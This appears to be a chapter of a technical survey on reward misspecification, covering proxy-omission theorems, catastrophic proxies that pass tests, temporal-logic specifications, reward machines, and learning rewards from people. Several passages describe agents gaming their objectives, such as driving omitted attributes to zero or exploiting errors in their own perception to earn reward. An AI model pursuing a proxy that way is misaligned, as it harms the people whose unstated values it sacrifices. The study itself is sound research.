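*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of such omissions. In the model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better. L is different from the dimension of the state. It takes 27 numbers to describe the arm and the mug, but a person might care about only three or four attributes, such as whether the mug is on the shelf and whether anything is broken. A bigger kitchen will usually have more state dimensions and more attributes that matter.

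The model makes several assumptions:

- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. Near the limit, gaining more of one attribute means giving up some of another.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.
- The robot receives a proxy that names only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and rises with each one it names.
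- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If a missing attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

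Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four values, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose none can be negative. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5, which reaches the limit exactly (4 × 5² = 100). If the proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement, the system ends with √50 ≈ 7.07 of each and zero of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1.

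Optimizing a proxy can raise utility for a while before lowering it. If revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, utility is 16. The system might first use up the spare capacity by raising revenue and engagement to about 3.7, which lifts utility to about 19.5. If it then trades diversity and well-being away equally, utility reaches 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Further optimization of the proxy then lowers utility to 14.1, below its starting value. For most of this process, an observer would have thought the proxy was working.

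In this example, omitting one attribute among many does little harm because no attribute can fall below zero. With the same kind of budget and a proxy that sums J of the L attributes, the final utility is 10√J, while the best possible is 10√L. Naming two attributes out of four preserves 71% of the available utility, and naming 99 out of 100 preserves 99.5%.

Theorem 2 covers the case where attributes can fall much further. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if omitting attributes can make utility arbitrarily low, in the following sense. For any u, any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute k, there is a threshold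 such that if k's lower bound is below it, optimising the proxy eventually reduces utility to u or lower.

For example, suppose the constraint is 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. If y can fall to −100, the robot lets it fall that far and x rises to about 4.3, so utility ends near −96. The four-attribute example can't produce a loss like this because squaring a negative number gives a positive one. Pushing diversity below zero would use up the budget instead of freeing it, contrary to the model's assumption about C.

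Neither theorem depends on how many attributes there are. A proxy that omits one attribute out of a thousand meets the same conditions as a proxy that omits one out of two. In this model, having more attributes makes an omission more likely but no more harmful. The damage depends on how low the omitted attribute can go.

### When omissions do harm

Neth (2026) uses the same two-attribute constraint in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a critique of the model. He argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. It is too weak because the theorem concerns what would happen if lower bounds were low enough, and they might not be. With both attributes bounded at zero, a robot that starts at (2, 2) and maximises x ends at about (4.25, 0). Utility rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the compactness condition holds.

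The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. One can squash the utility in this example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The condition then fails, but the proxy still leads to the same disappointing corner. Neth writes that proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

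He proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum now and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. By Theorem 1, full optimisation must then leave the person worse off. A robot that starts at (3, 3) meets this condition, and utility falls from 6 to 4.25. The condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, but one can apply it to a particular kitchen by asking whether the goal omits anything whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain.

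Another of the model's assumptions looks doubtful in a kitchen. Theorem 1 requires that lowering any attribute missing from the proxy frees capacity for the attributes in it. But a robot rewarded for placing mugs on a shelf gains nothing by breaking a glass on the far counter. If the glass stands on the robot's shortest route, breaking it saves time, and the theorem's reasoning applies. The dangerous omissions are therefore the ones that compete with the stated goal for time, space or effort. They are probably a small share of everything a designer leaves out, which may be why robots with very incomplete goals often do acceptable work.

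Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe solutions. If the robot keeps the attributes missing from the proxy constant, and the proxy agrees with the true utility under that restriction, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. A person can also guide the world to its best state by repeatedly changing which attributes the proxy includes while the robot keeps the others fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring how much each attribute matters in each state, and people use proxies because they can't measure that. The objection gets stronger as the number of attributes grows.

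### Naming everything and weighing it wrongly

A proxy can also include every attribute that matters but weight them wrongly. Neth points out that a designer may know everything that matters but not how much each thing matters, and so use an unweighted sum. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, analysed proxies that rise with every attribute the person cares about but may trade them off at different rates than the person would.

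Their result concerns the states where improving any attribute would worsen another. If the set of feasible attribute values is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a utility of η or less exactly when at least one of those states has a utility of η or less. Their example is a restaurant program that values both meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades one off against the other at the wrong rate, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

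In the four-attribute example, some proxy that includes all four attributes leads to a state with 10 of one and none of the others, for a utility of only 10. Only a large error in the weights gets close to that result. If the proxy is a weighted sum and gives one attribute twice its proper weight, the final utility is 18.9 instead of 20. At ten times the proper weight, it is 12.8. A designer who includes all four attributes and guesses their weights to within a factor of two does quite well here, and better than one who weights two attributes perfectly and omits the others.

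### How much does the designer have to say?

A goal that is hard to find can still be easy to state, because the search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions while the description grows only linearly. If each axis is divided into 20 intervals, specifying one interval takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Doing this for six axes takes about 26 bits, roughly as much as four characters of plain text.

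Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the description is much longer when the agent is highly capable and the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Naming a single good outcome isn't enough, because the world may not allow it. The designer needs a list of alternatives long enough for at least one to be attainable. Their lower bound on the information in a safe reward function is

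bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, to compare the lowest acceptable performance with the performance that results from maximising an unrelated reward function. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

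The bound can be large or small depending on these two numbers. Suppose the best outcome scores 1, acceptable performance is 0.5, and an unrelated reward function achieves 0.01, including a small allowance for its variability. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply 2.3 million bits, a manageable amount at under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach much higher figures for a program that maintains a company's software. They define an outcome as everything the program will ever observe, so one outcome might take terabytes to write down, and the list might need millions or billions of them.

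Those figures rest on the assumption that knowing the reward for one outcome doesn't help predict the reward for any other. But a person who likes a mug in one position will almost certainly like it a millimetre to the left. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version of the result, in which outcomes are grouped so that all those in a group have the same reward. The same formula holds, with p now measuring how attainable a whole group is. They argue that p stays tiny if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments.

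That doesn't apply to the task of putting a mug on a shelf. No robot could reproduce one exact sequence of camera images in every kitchen, but almost any kitchen with a shelf allows some sequence that ends with the mug on it. The group of such sequences is therefore far more attainable than any one sequence in it, which makes the bound small. The argument is stronger for open-ended objectives, where nobody knows how to sort the outcomes into groups.

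### Checking a goal in a finite world

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a proxy must be before it is safe to optimise without limit. Their model world has a finite number of states, |X|. The person's value function, f, and the agent's proxy for it, g, score each state from 0 to 1. A test establishes that f and g differ in at most a fraction β of the states. The proxy is *catastrophic* if the expected value of f falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation grows without limit, whatever the starting distribution and the method of optimisation.

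If f isn't constant and no state has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|. One such proxy equals f everywhere except at f's worst state, where its value is 1. An unlimited optimiser of this proxy chooses that state. If β is below 1/|X|, a proxy with even one error fails the test, so only f itself passes.

Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which gives four settings. The best setting is worth 0.9, two slower ones are worth 0.7 and 0.4, and the one in which two trains collide is worth 0. A proxy that assigns the same values to the first three but 1 to the collision is correct for 75% of the settings. With n two-way switches there are 2<sup>n</sup> settings, and the bound is 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten switches and 1 in a million for twenty.

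The result is less worrying if some states are perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then also lower the value of every perfect state, because an optimiser might otherwise settle in one of them. If f takes at least three different values, such a proxy can pass the test only if the test allows errors in at least one more state than the number of perfect ones. When a tenth of all settings are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about more than a tenth of all settings, however many switches there are.

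The goal's share of the space therefore determines how accurate the proxy has to be, as well as how hard the goal is to find. If only one cell in 64 million is perfect, two errors are enough for catastrophe. A looser success criterion makes the goal easier to reach and harder to corrupt, provided the person really is content with everything it accepts. Some risk remains, because a proxy can lead to a poor state without meeting this strict definition of catastrophe.

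### Checking a goal in a continuous world

In the continuous model, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. A value function f is continuous and takes both the values 0 and 1. A proxy g passes the test if, for a state drawn from some fixed sampling density, g differs from f by more than α with probability less than β. The theorem is that for every such f, and every α and β strictly between 0 and 1, there is a catastrophic proxy that passes.

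The dimension n doesn't appear in the theorem's statement, and the worked example has n = 1. Because the result already holds in one dimension, it isn't evidence that high dimension makes a goal uncheckable. The proof first trims the highest and lowest values of f slightly. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and another that falls to 0 somewhere else so that the proxy still covers the full range. However small β is, the spikes can be made so narrow that the test almost always misses them.

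As the number of dimensions grows, an error in the proxy can extend across more of every variable's range and still be too rare for a test to find. Suppose the test samples states uniformly and the proxy may be badly wrong in a box that takes up 1% of the space. On a line, the box covers 1% of the axis. In six dimensions it can cover 46% of every axis, and in the 27 dimensions of the arm and mug, 84%.

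Ruling out sudden spikes makes checking possible in principle. Suppose that neither f nor g changes by more than 2 over a distance of 1. A catastrophic proxy has a point where g is 1 and f is 0. The gap shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance from that point, so f and g still differ by more than 0.2 everywhere within a distance of 0.2. If the point isn't near the edge of the space, that region makes up 40% of a line, 3.4% of a cube and 0.03% of a six-dimensional space. A 95% chance of hitting it would require about 6, 90 or 9,000 random tests, respectively.

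In 27 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 10<sup>23</sup> tests. Smoothness makes a finite check possible, but in high dimensions the check can still require too many tests to run. Physical goals are also not always smooth, because a few millimetres can make the difference between a mug staying on the shelf and falling off.

### Existence and likelihood

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they note that the proof doesn't show how often training produces one. They describe their spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the reward functions that training produces, and their model doesn't include one.

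Errors more ordinary than a constructed spike can also be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a small reward for an intermediate step that matters only because it leads to the real goal. In its main example, the agent can stay at the intermediate step and receive a twentieth of the goal's reward at every moment. Reaching the goal gives the full reward but sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a very long time. The best policy under this proxy therefore never goes on to the goal.

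The theorems also assume unlimited optimisation. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe gives each state a probability proportional to its starting probability times e<sup>kg</sup>, where g is the state's score on the proxy and k is the optimisation pressure. Suppose a railway has 20 switches, and so just over a million settings, all equally likely at the start. Every setting is worth 0.9 to the person and scores 0.9 on the proxy, except one that causes a collision, which is worth 0 to the person but scores 1 on the proxy. At k = 100, the collision has a probability of about 2%. At k = 200, the probability is 99.8%. A team that raised the pressure gradually would see almost nothing wrong for a long time, and then a collision would quickly become almost certain.

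This optimiser can find the collision however rare it is. A policy that learns by trial and error must first encounter it, and a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Rarity can therefore make bad states as hard for a policy to find as good ones. It offers less protection when the reward rises on the way to the bad state, because training can then follow the increasing reward.

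Marklund and colleagues show that limited optimisation pressure can also be useful. Their baseline is an agent that knows nothing about its environment, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there. They prove that, however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy of that size combined with some level of pressure does better than this baseline, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This too is an existence proof, so it doesn't tell a designer which pressure to choose. Cross and colleagues draw a similar practical conclusion and favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the best.

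### Why a large space can still be manageable

The number of dimensions in a state is often a poor measure of how hard a task is. A better measure is the effective dimension, the number of quantities the agent has to get right. The goal "the mug is on the shelf" may depend only on the mug's three coordinates. If each coordinate must fall within a window covering 5% of its range, the goal takes up 1/8,000 of the state space, whether the full state has 27 dimensions or 270.

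Physical constraints further reduce the number of dimensions. When a mug stands upright on a shelf, the shelf fixes its height and two of its angles, leaving two coordinates and a rotation. A robot that moves a standing mug around therefore searches three dimensions rather than the six of the mug's full position and orientation.

Dividing a task into stages shortens a random search because the numbers of tries for each stage are added rather than multiplied. If grasping a mug requires three quantities to be right and placing it requires another three, searching for all six at once takes about 64 million tries. If the robot learns the grasp first and then the placement, each takes about 8,000 tries, provided that the robot keeps hold of the mug in between. Jewett and Saisubramanian's map of rooms and keys uses the same principle.

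Learning algorithms can exploit regularities that nobody has written down. Gupta and colleagues point to theoretical work in which the environment's dynamics or values depend linearly on a list of features. The difficulty of learning then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. Smoothness helps for a similar reason, since an attempt that ends near the goal provides information about the goal. Board games must have structure of this kind too, because AlphaZero learned chess from a tiny fraction of the game's 10<sup>47</sup> states.

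Learning a task can depend on far fewer dimensions than the user cares about. A policy can learn to put a mug on a shelf while ignoring the position of every glass that doesn't block its way, and ignoring them makes learning faster. But the user still wants the glasses intact. Once someone has thought of the glasses, a tester can also narrow the search for failures by placing them along the arm's likely path instead of sampling all their possible positions.

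## Can a formal language state a physical goal exactly?

Once a designer has thought of the glasses, they still have to specify that the robot must never break one. A penalty discourages breaking a glass but doesn't forbid it. The designer can state the prohibition directly in **linear temporal logic** (LTL), a formal language for describing how facts may change over time. Computer scientists first used it to specify and verify the behaviour of computer systems.

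Suppose a person tells a robot to rinse a mug, put it on the shelf within a minute, and never press on anything with more than 20 newtons. This instruction contains an order, a deadline and a safety condition. To write it in LTL, the designer first chooses propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each time step. Here they are *clean*, *on shelf* and *gentle*, where *gentle* means that the force is at most 20 newtons. Three operators then describe how these propositions must behave over time:

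- G p ("always p") means that p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually p") means that p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("p until q") means that q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.

Apart from the deadline, the task is then

(not *on shelf* U *clean*) and F *on shelf* and G *gentle*

The "until" condition also requires the mug to become clean at some point, so the robot can't satisfy it by leaving a dirty mug in the sink.

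Combining operators gives other kinds of goals. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses the standard exercise of swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there as F G *up*. The earlier drawer task becomes F (*out* and F *back in*), and a robot that does nothing fails it.

### Margins and their units

LTL counts steps rather than seconds, and a deadline needs a separate term for every step. **Signal temporal logic** puts time limits on the operators and replaces propositions with inequalities between measured quantities. If d is the mug's distance from its target in centimetres and f is the force in newtons, two of the requirements are

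F<sub>[0,59]</sub> G<sub>[0,1]</sub> (d ≤ 2) and G<sub>[0,60]</sub> (f ≤ 20)

The mug must spend at least one full second within 2 cm of its target during the minute, and the force must never exceed 20 N.

A program can also compute a **robustness score**, the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks the formula. Each inequality has a margin, such as 2 − d. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means the run breaks it.

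Suppose the robot holds the mug 1.4 cm from its target and the force peaks at 17 N. Dividing each margin by its limit gives

(2 − 1.4) / 2 = 0.30 for position

(20 − 17) / 20 = 0.15 for force

The score is the smaller number, 0.15, which comes from the force condition. With this score, the run would still pass if every true distance were up to 0.3 cm greater than measured and every true force up to 3 N greater.

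The choice of scale can change which condition governs, and even which of two successful runs scores higher. Compare this run (A) with another (B) that holds the mug 1.6 cm away with a peak force of 12 N:

| Scale | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of each limit | min(0.30, 0.15) = 0.15 | min(0.20, 0.40) = 0.20 | B |
| Centimetres and newtons | min(0.6, 3) = 0.6 | min(0.4, 8) = 0.4 | A |
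| Millimetres and newtons | min(6, 3) = 3 | min(4, 8) = 4 | B |

Both runs pass on every scale, but a policy trained to maximise the score would learn different behaviour depending on the scale. With centimetres and newtons, run A could improve its score by centring the mug better but not by pressing more gently. Dividing by the limits makes the choice of units irrelevant, but it still gives 0.2 cm the same importance as 2 N, and someone has to decide whether that is right.

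Taking the minimum also discards information. A momentary force of 17 N scores the same as a full minute at 17 N. Once the robot has pressed with 30 N, its normalised score can't rise above −0.5, and the score is −0.5 anywhere it holds the mug within 3 cm of the target.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes no available action satisfies every condition. A car may have to cross a lane marking to avoid a pedestrian, and a formula that forbids both crossing the line and hitting the pedestrian then rejects every option. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) handles such conflicts by ranking the rules. Censi and colleagues developed the method for self-driving cars at nuTonomy.

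Each rule in a rulebook assigns each trajectory a number measuring how badly the trajectory violates that rule. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a higher-priority rule that A violates less. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, swerving half a metre over the line is better than hitting a pedestrian. The method compares violations only within the same rule, so it doesn't need to convert metres into injuries.

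The drawback is that the slightest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one, however large. If keeping a metre from parked cars ranked above staying in lane, a car would swerve far over the line to gain a missing centimetre of clearance. The designer therefore has to define each violation carefully and decide when it is too small to count. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, which is reasonable when the law or local custom doesn't settle their order. If one trajectory then does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, the rulebook doesn't determine which to choose.

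### Reward machines

A formula applies to a whole run, but reinforcement learning needs rewards along the way. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) describes how a small automaton can supply them. A **reward machine** has a finite number of stages, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. The machine for the mug starts in "dirty" and moves to "clean" when the robot rinses the mug. It then moves to "done", with a reward of 1, when the mug reaches the shelf. Pressing too hard or shelving a dirty mug moves the machine to "failed", with no reward.

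A program called a **labelling function** checks which propositions are true after each action, and the machine changes stage accordingly. The policy receives the current stage along with its usual observations, because the camera image may not show whether the robot has already rinsed the mug.

This memory is sometimes essential. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and a car that never visits can both end up repeating the same movement forever, so if the reward depends only on the current movement, their long-run average rewards are identical. A reward machine can distinguish them by recording the visit, but it can't count visits without limit because it has a finite number of stages.

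A program can also generate shaping rewards from the machine's stages. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. With γ = 0.9, their method gives a bonus of 0.09 for each step spent looking for coffee and 0.9 for breaking a decoration before finding the coffee. Breaking a decoration earns no more than wandering forever, which also earns 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. The bonuses follow the potential-based form, so they add the same 0.9 to every policy's return, and only delivering the coffee earns more.

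This shaping helped in grid worlds but not in environments with continuous states, where two other methods that use the stages worked better. For each movement the robot makes, the *counterfactual* method computes what the machine would have done from every possible stage, so one movement gives several training examples. The *hierarchical* method learns a separate skill for each move between stages.

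Toro Icarte and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using large forces. By the end of training, the counterfactual method averaged about nine laps per attempt and the hierarchical method about six, over 20 training runs. Without either method, the same underlying algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps, even though its policy also received the current stage as input.

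The hierarchical policy did worse because it learned to reach each point at full speed and then overshot, while the counterfactual policy slowed down in time to turn. Overshooting didn't matter on a second task, running to a distant point as fast as possible, and the hierarchical policy got there in under 90 steps. The counterfactual policy was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

The designer still has to choose how much reward each stage earns. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) notes that these rewards often need calibration to prevent unintended behaviour. Its method uses an automaton only to rank trajectories, mainly by how many subtasks each completes and then by its distance from the next one, and trains a reward function to agree with the rankings. This avoids setting rewards by hand, but the designer still has to choose a measure of distance, and straight-line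 distance would be as misleading here as in the U-shaped maze.

### How far a guarantee reaches in a continuous world

Most theory about learning from temporal logic assumes a finite number of states. In *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020) extend it to continuous states by dividing the space into cells and letting the learner see only which cell it is in. For a given policy, the probability of satisfying the formula in the real system differs from the probability in the version with cells by at most

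ε = T × δ × H × L

Here T is the number of steps allowed, δ is the size of a cell, and L is the volume of the region the formula refers to. H limits how sharply the probabilities of the next state can change when the current state changes slightly. A suitable learning algorithm eventually finds a policy whose probability of success is within 2ε of the best possible.

Lavaei and colleagues applied this to keeping a simulated room between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps, with temperature as the only state variable. With cells 0.01 °C wide, the learned policy succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.970, close to the maximum of 0.975 for the version with cells. The error bound was 0.247, so the theorem guaranteed only that the best achievable probability in the continuous system was at least 0.73. With cells 0.05 °C wide, the bound was 1.23, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't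 differ by more than 1. Because the bound is proportional to cell width, reducing it to 0.01 would take about 5,000 cells for this one variable.

They also trained a controller for a simulated car with seven state variables, which had to swerve around an obstacle on a two-lane road. Without rewards derived from the automaton, training had no success in 10,000 attempts. With them, the car learned the manoeuvre in under 5,000. But the team used a neural-network method that the theorem doesn't cover, so this controller has no guarantee. Dividing each of the car's variables into even 20 intervals would give 1.28 billion cells, and 40 intervals were too few for the room's single variable.

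The theorem also requires the designer to know an upper limit on H. In a linear system with normally distributed noise, H is inversely proportional to the size of the noise, so a more precise robot gets a weaker guarantee. Abrupt contact effects, such as a mug tipping off the edge of a shelf, are likely to cause a similar problem.

### What no finite amount of practice can guarantee

Yang and colleagues proved a more basic limit, which holds even when the number of states is finite. They asked which LTL formulas are *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable. The designer chooses a tolerance and a confidence level. After a finite number of trials, the algorithm must produce, with at least that confidence, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within that tolerance of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on the size of the environment but not on its unknown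 probabilities.

They proved that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. This rules out "eventually reach the shelf" and "never drop the mug" when they have no time limit.

To see why, imagine two actions that usually do nothing. At each try, one has a small probability p of leading to the goal, and the other has the same probability of leading to a trap with no escape. Until the agent has seen one of these events, it can only guess which action is which. If δ now stands for the permitted chance of failure, the number of trials N must satisfy

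N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 trials when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and could be even smaller, no number of trials is enough for every environment. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the number of trials that existing algorithms needed also rose steeply as p fell.

A time limit makes such rare events much less important. Suppose a grip has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at each step, and the robot takes 100 steps per second. The chance of dropping the mug within a minute is about 0.6%, so a learner that has never seen a slip can still estimate the one-minute risk almost correctly. But if the robot has to hold the mug forever, it is certain to drop it eventually. The mug task with its one-minute deadline is therefore learnable under the theorem, provided that its safety condition also ends after a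 minute.

### Logics that can be learned

One reply is to make the distant future count for less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a discounted version of the logic is PAC-learnable. With a discount factor λ, "eventually p" is worth λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and "always p" is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. Two goals joined by "and" are worth the smaller of their two values. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the idea to objectives whose value a program can estimate as closely as required from a long enough initial part of a run.

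Discounting weakens what the formula requires. With λ = 0.99 and 100 steps per second, a robot that drops the mug after five seconds still scores 0.993 for "never drop the mug". Combining conditions can weaken them further. If the mug reaches the shelf at step 100, that part of the goal scores 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37. If the robot presses too hard for the first time at step 50, the safety part scores 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39. The combined score is the smaller of the two, so the unsafe force does not lower it. Giving each condition its own discount factor could correct this, but Alur and colleagues show that the best policy may then need unlimited memory.

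Another reply is to use a logic for runs of fixed length, which suits most household tasks. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) notes that an early algorithm with guarantees for such tasks needed more data as the time limit grew. Such a logic also can't distinguish "always eventually p" from "eventually always p". Alur and colleagues point out that both reduce to p being true at the end of the run. If p is "the stove is off", a robot that keeps turning the stove on and off can satisfy both by having it off at the last step.

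A designer can also keep the original logic and accept a weaker guarantee. PAC learning is possible if the designer knows the smallest non-zero probability in the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that guesses this probability as 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, while tightening its other tolerances at the same rate. The paper proves that, with probability 1, every policy the algorithm produces after some finite stage is optimal. That stage depends on unknown features of the environment, so a user can't tell when training has reached it.

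### Where the propositions come from

Language models can now write much of the formal specification from a plain-language instruction. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn a written task and an image of the environment into a reward machine and code for its labelling function. A second model critiques each draft, and a person can correct the result. On most of the simulated robot-arm tasks in the study, policies trained with these reward machines succeeded more often than policies trained with a sparse reward.

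This shows that the generated stages helped the robots learn, but it is weaker evidence that the model translated the goals correctly. Training added the machine's reward to the environment's own reward, so the robots still learned partly from a success test that the model did not write. In a separate check on 1,000 grid-world tasks, larger models wrote correct machines more reliably, but another language model graded them.

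However good the formula is, a robot still has to recognise a mug and decide whether it is on the shelf. Operators such as "eventually" and "always" can magnify small errors in these judgements, because one wrong reading can satisfy "eventually" or violate "always". Suppose a detector wrongly reports *on shelf* in one reading out of 1,000, and the robot takes ten readings per second. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in a minute is 1 − 0.999<sup>600</sup> ≈ 45%. Requiring a second of consecutive positive readings would almost eliminate false reports from independent errors, but it wouldn't help if the camera's angle hid a gap between the mug and the shelf in every frame.

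*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports that policies trained with simple ways of handling this uncertainty exploited errors in their own estimates, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour. Suppose a robot looks at a mug ten times and estimates a 30% chance each time that it is clean. If it treats the looks as independent, it calculates a 97% chance that the mug was clean at least once, although it has learned almost nothing since the first look. A policy could then earn reward by staring at a dirty mug instead of rinsing it. The better-performing method uses the robot's whole history to estimate which stage of the task it has reached, instead of judging each proposition separately.

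## Can the goal be learned from people?

A person who can't define "the mug is clean and on the shelf" in code can still put a clean mug on a shelf, say which of two attempts looks better, and recognise a finished job. These demonstrations and judgments are evidence of the intended goal. A program can learn a reward function from them, but the learned reward then has to cover situations that nobody demonstrated or judged.

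### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. Imitation learning instead trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. A robot that has learned the reward, rather than only the actions, could in principle pursue it in a kitchen with a different layout, or find a better route than the demonstrator did.

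People don't behave perfectly or repeat themselves exactly, so the program needs a rule that links rewards to imperfect behaviour. The *maximum-entropy* form assumes that better trajectories are exponentially more likely. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = e<sup>R(τ)</sup> / Σ e<sup>R(τ′)</sup>

Here R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and the sum runs over every trajectory the person could have taken. Among all distributions with the same average reward, this one is the most spread out, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible about the demonstrator beyond that average. The program adjusts R to make the observed demonstrations as probable as possible. A continuous world has infinitely many trajectories, so the program has to estimate the sum from samples.

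Suppose a person carrying mugs can walk straight past some glasses or take a detour that lasts four seconds longer, and takes the detour nine times out of ten. Under the formula, the detour's total reward must be higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the person's reward charges a for each second and b for the risk to the glasses, then

b − 4a = 2.2

One equation can't determine two numbers. The person may not mind the time at all (a = 0, b = 2.2), or may mind both the time and the risk (a = 1, b = 6.2). Both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. But in a kitchen where the detour takes ten seconds longer than the direct route, a robot that followed the same formula would still take the detour 90% of the time under the first reward, and only about 2% of the time under the second. Watching the person in that kitchen would provide a second equation and determine both numbers. Demonstrations in varied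 surroundings are therefore more useful than repetitions in one place.

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless because it doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. For example, a potential-based bonus adds the same amount to every trajectory from a given starting point, so it cancels out of the formula and can't be inferred from demonstrations. Many more rewards fit if the program assumes that the demonstrator is perfect. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration.

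A deeper problem is that the program doesn't know how well the person pursues their own goals. To account for this, R in the formula becomes βR, where β measures how reliably the person acts on the reward. The program can infer only the product from demonstrations. Someone with a reward of R and β = 1 behaves exactly like someone with a reward of −R and β = −1, who reliably does the opposite of what they want. The second explanation is absurd, but no number of demonstrations can rule it out. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because both take about as long to state.

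The everyday version of this problem is a person who knocks over a glass on one trip in ten. A program can't tell from the trips alone whether that was a slip or indifference, so it needs an assumption about human error before it can learn what people want. (Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to a reward that a designer has written, and treats it as evidence about the goal.)

### Asking which attempt looks better

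Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, especially for a robot whose body is nothing like a person's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare video clips one to two seconds long. Three processes run at the same time. A policy trains in simulation to maximise the score from a reward model. A program selects pairs of clips from this training, and a person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

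The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives clip A a total of R<sub>A</sub> and clip B a total of R<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e<sup>R<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>B</sub></sup>)

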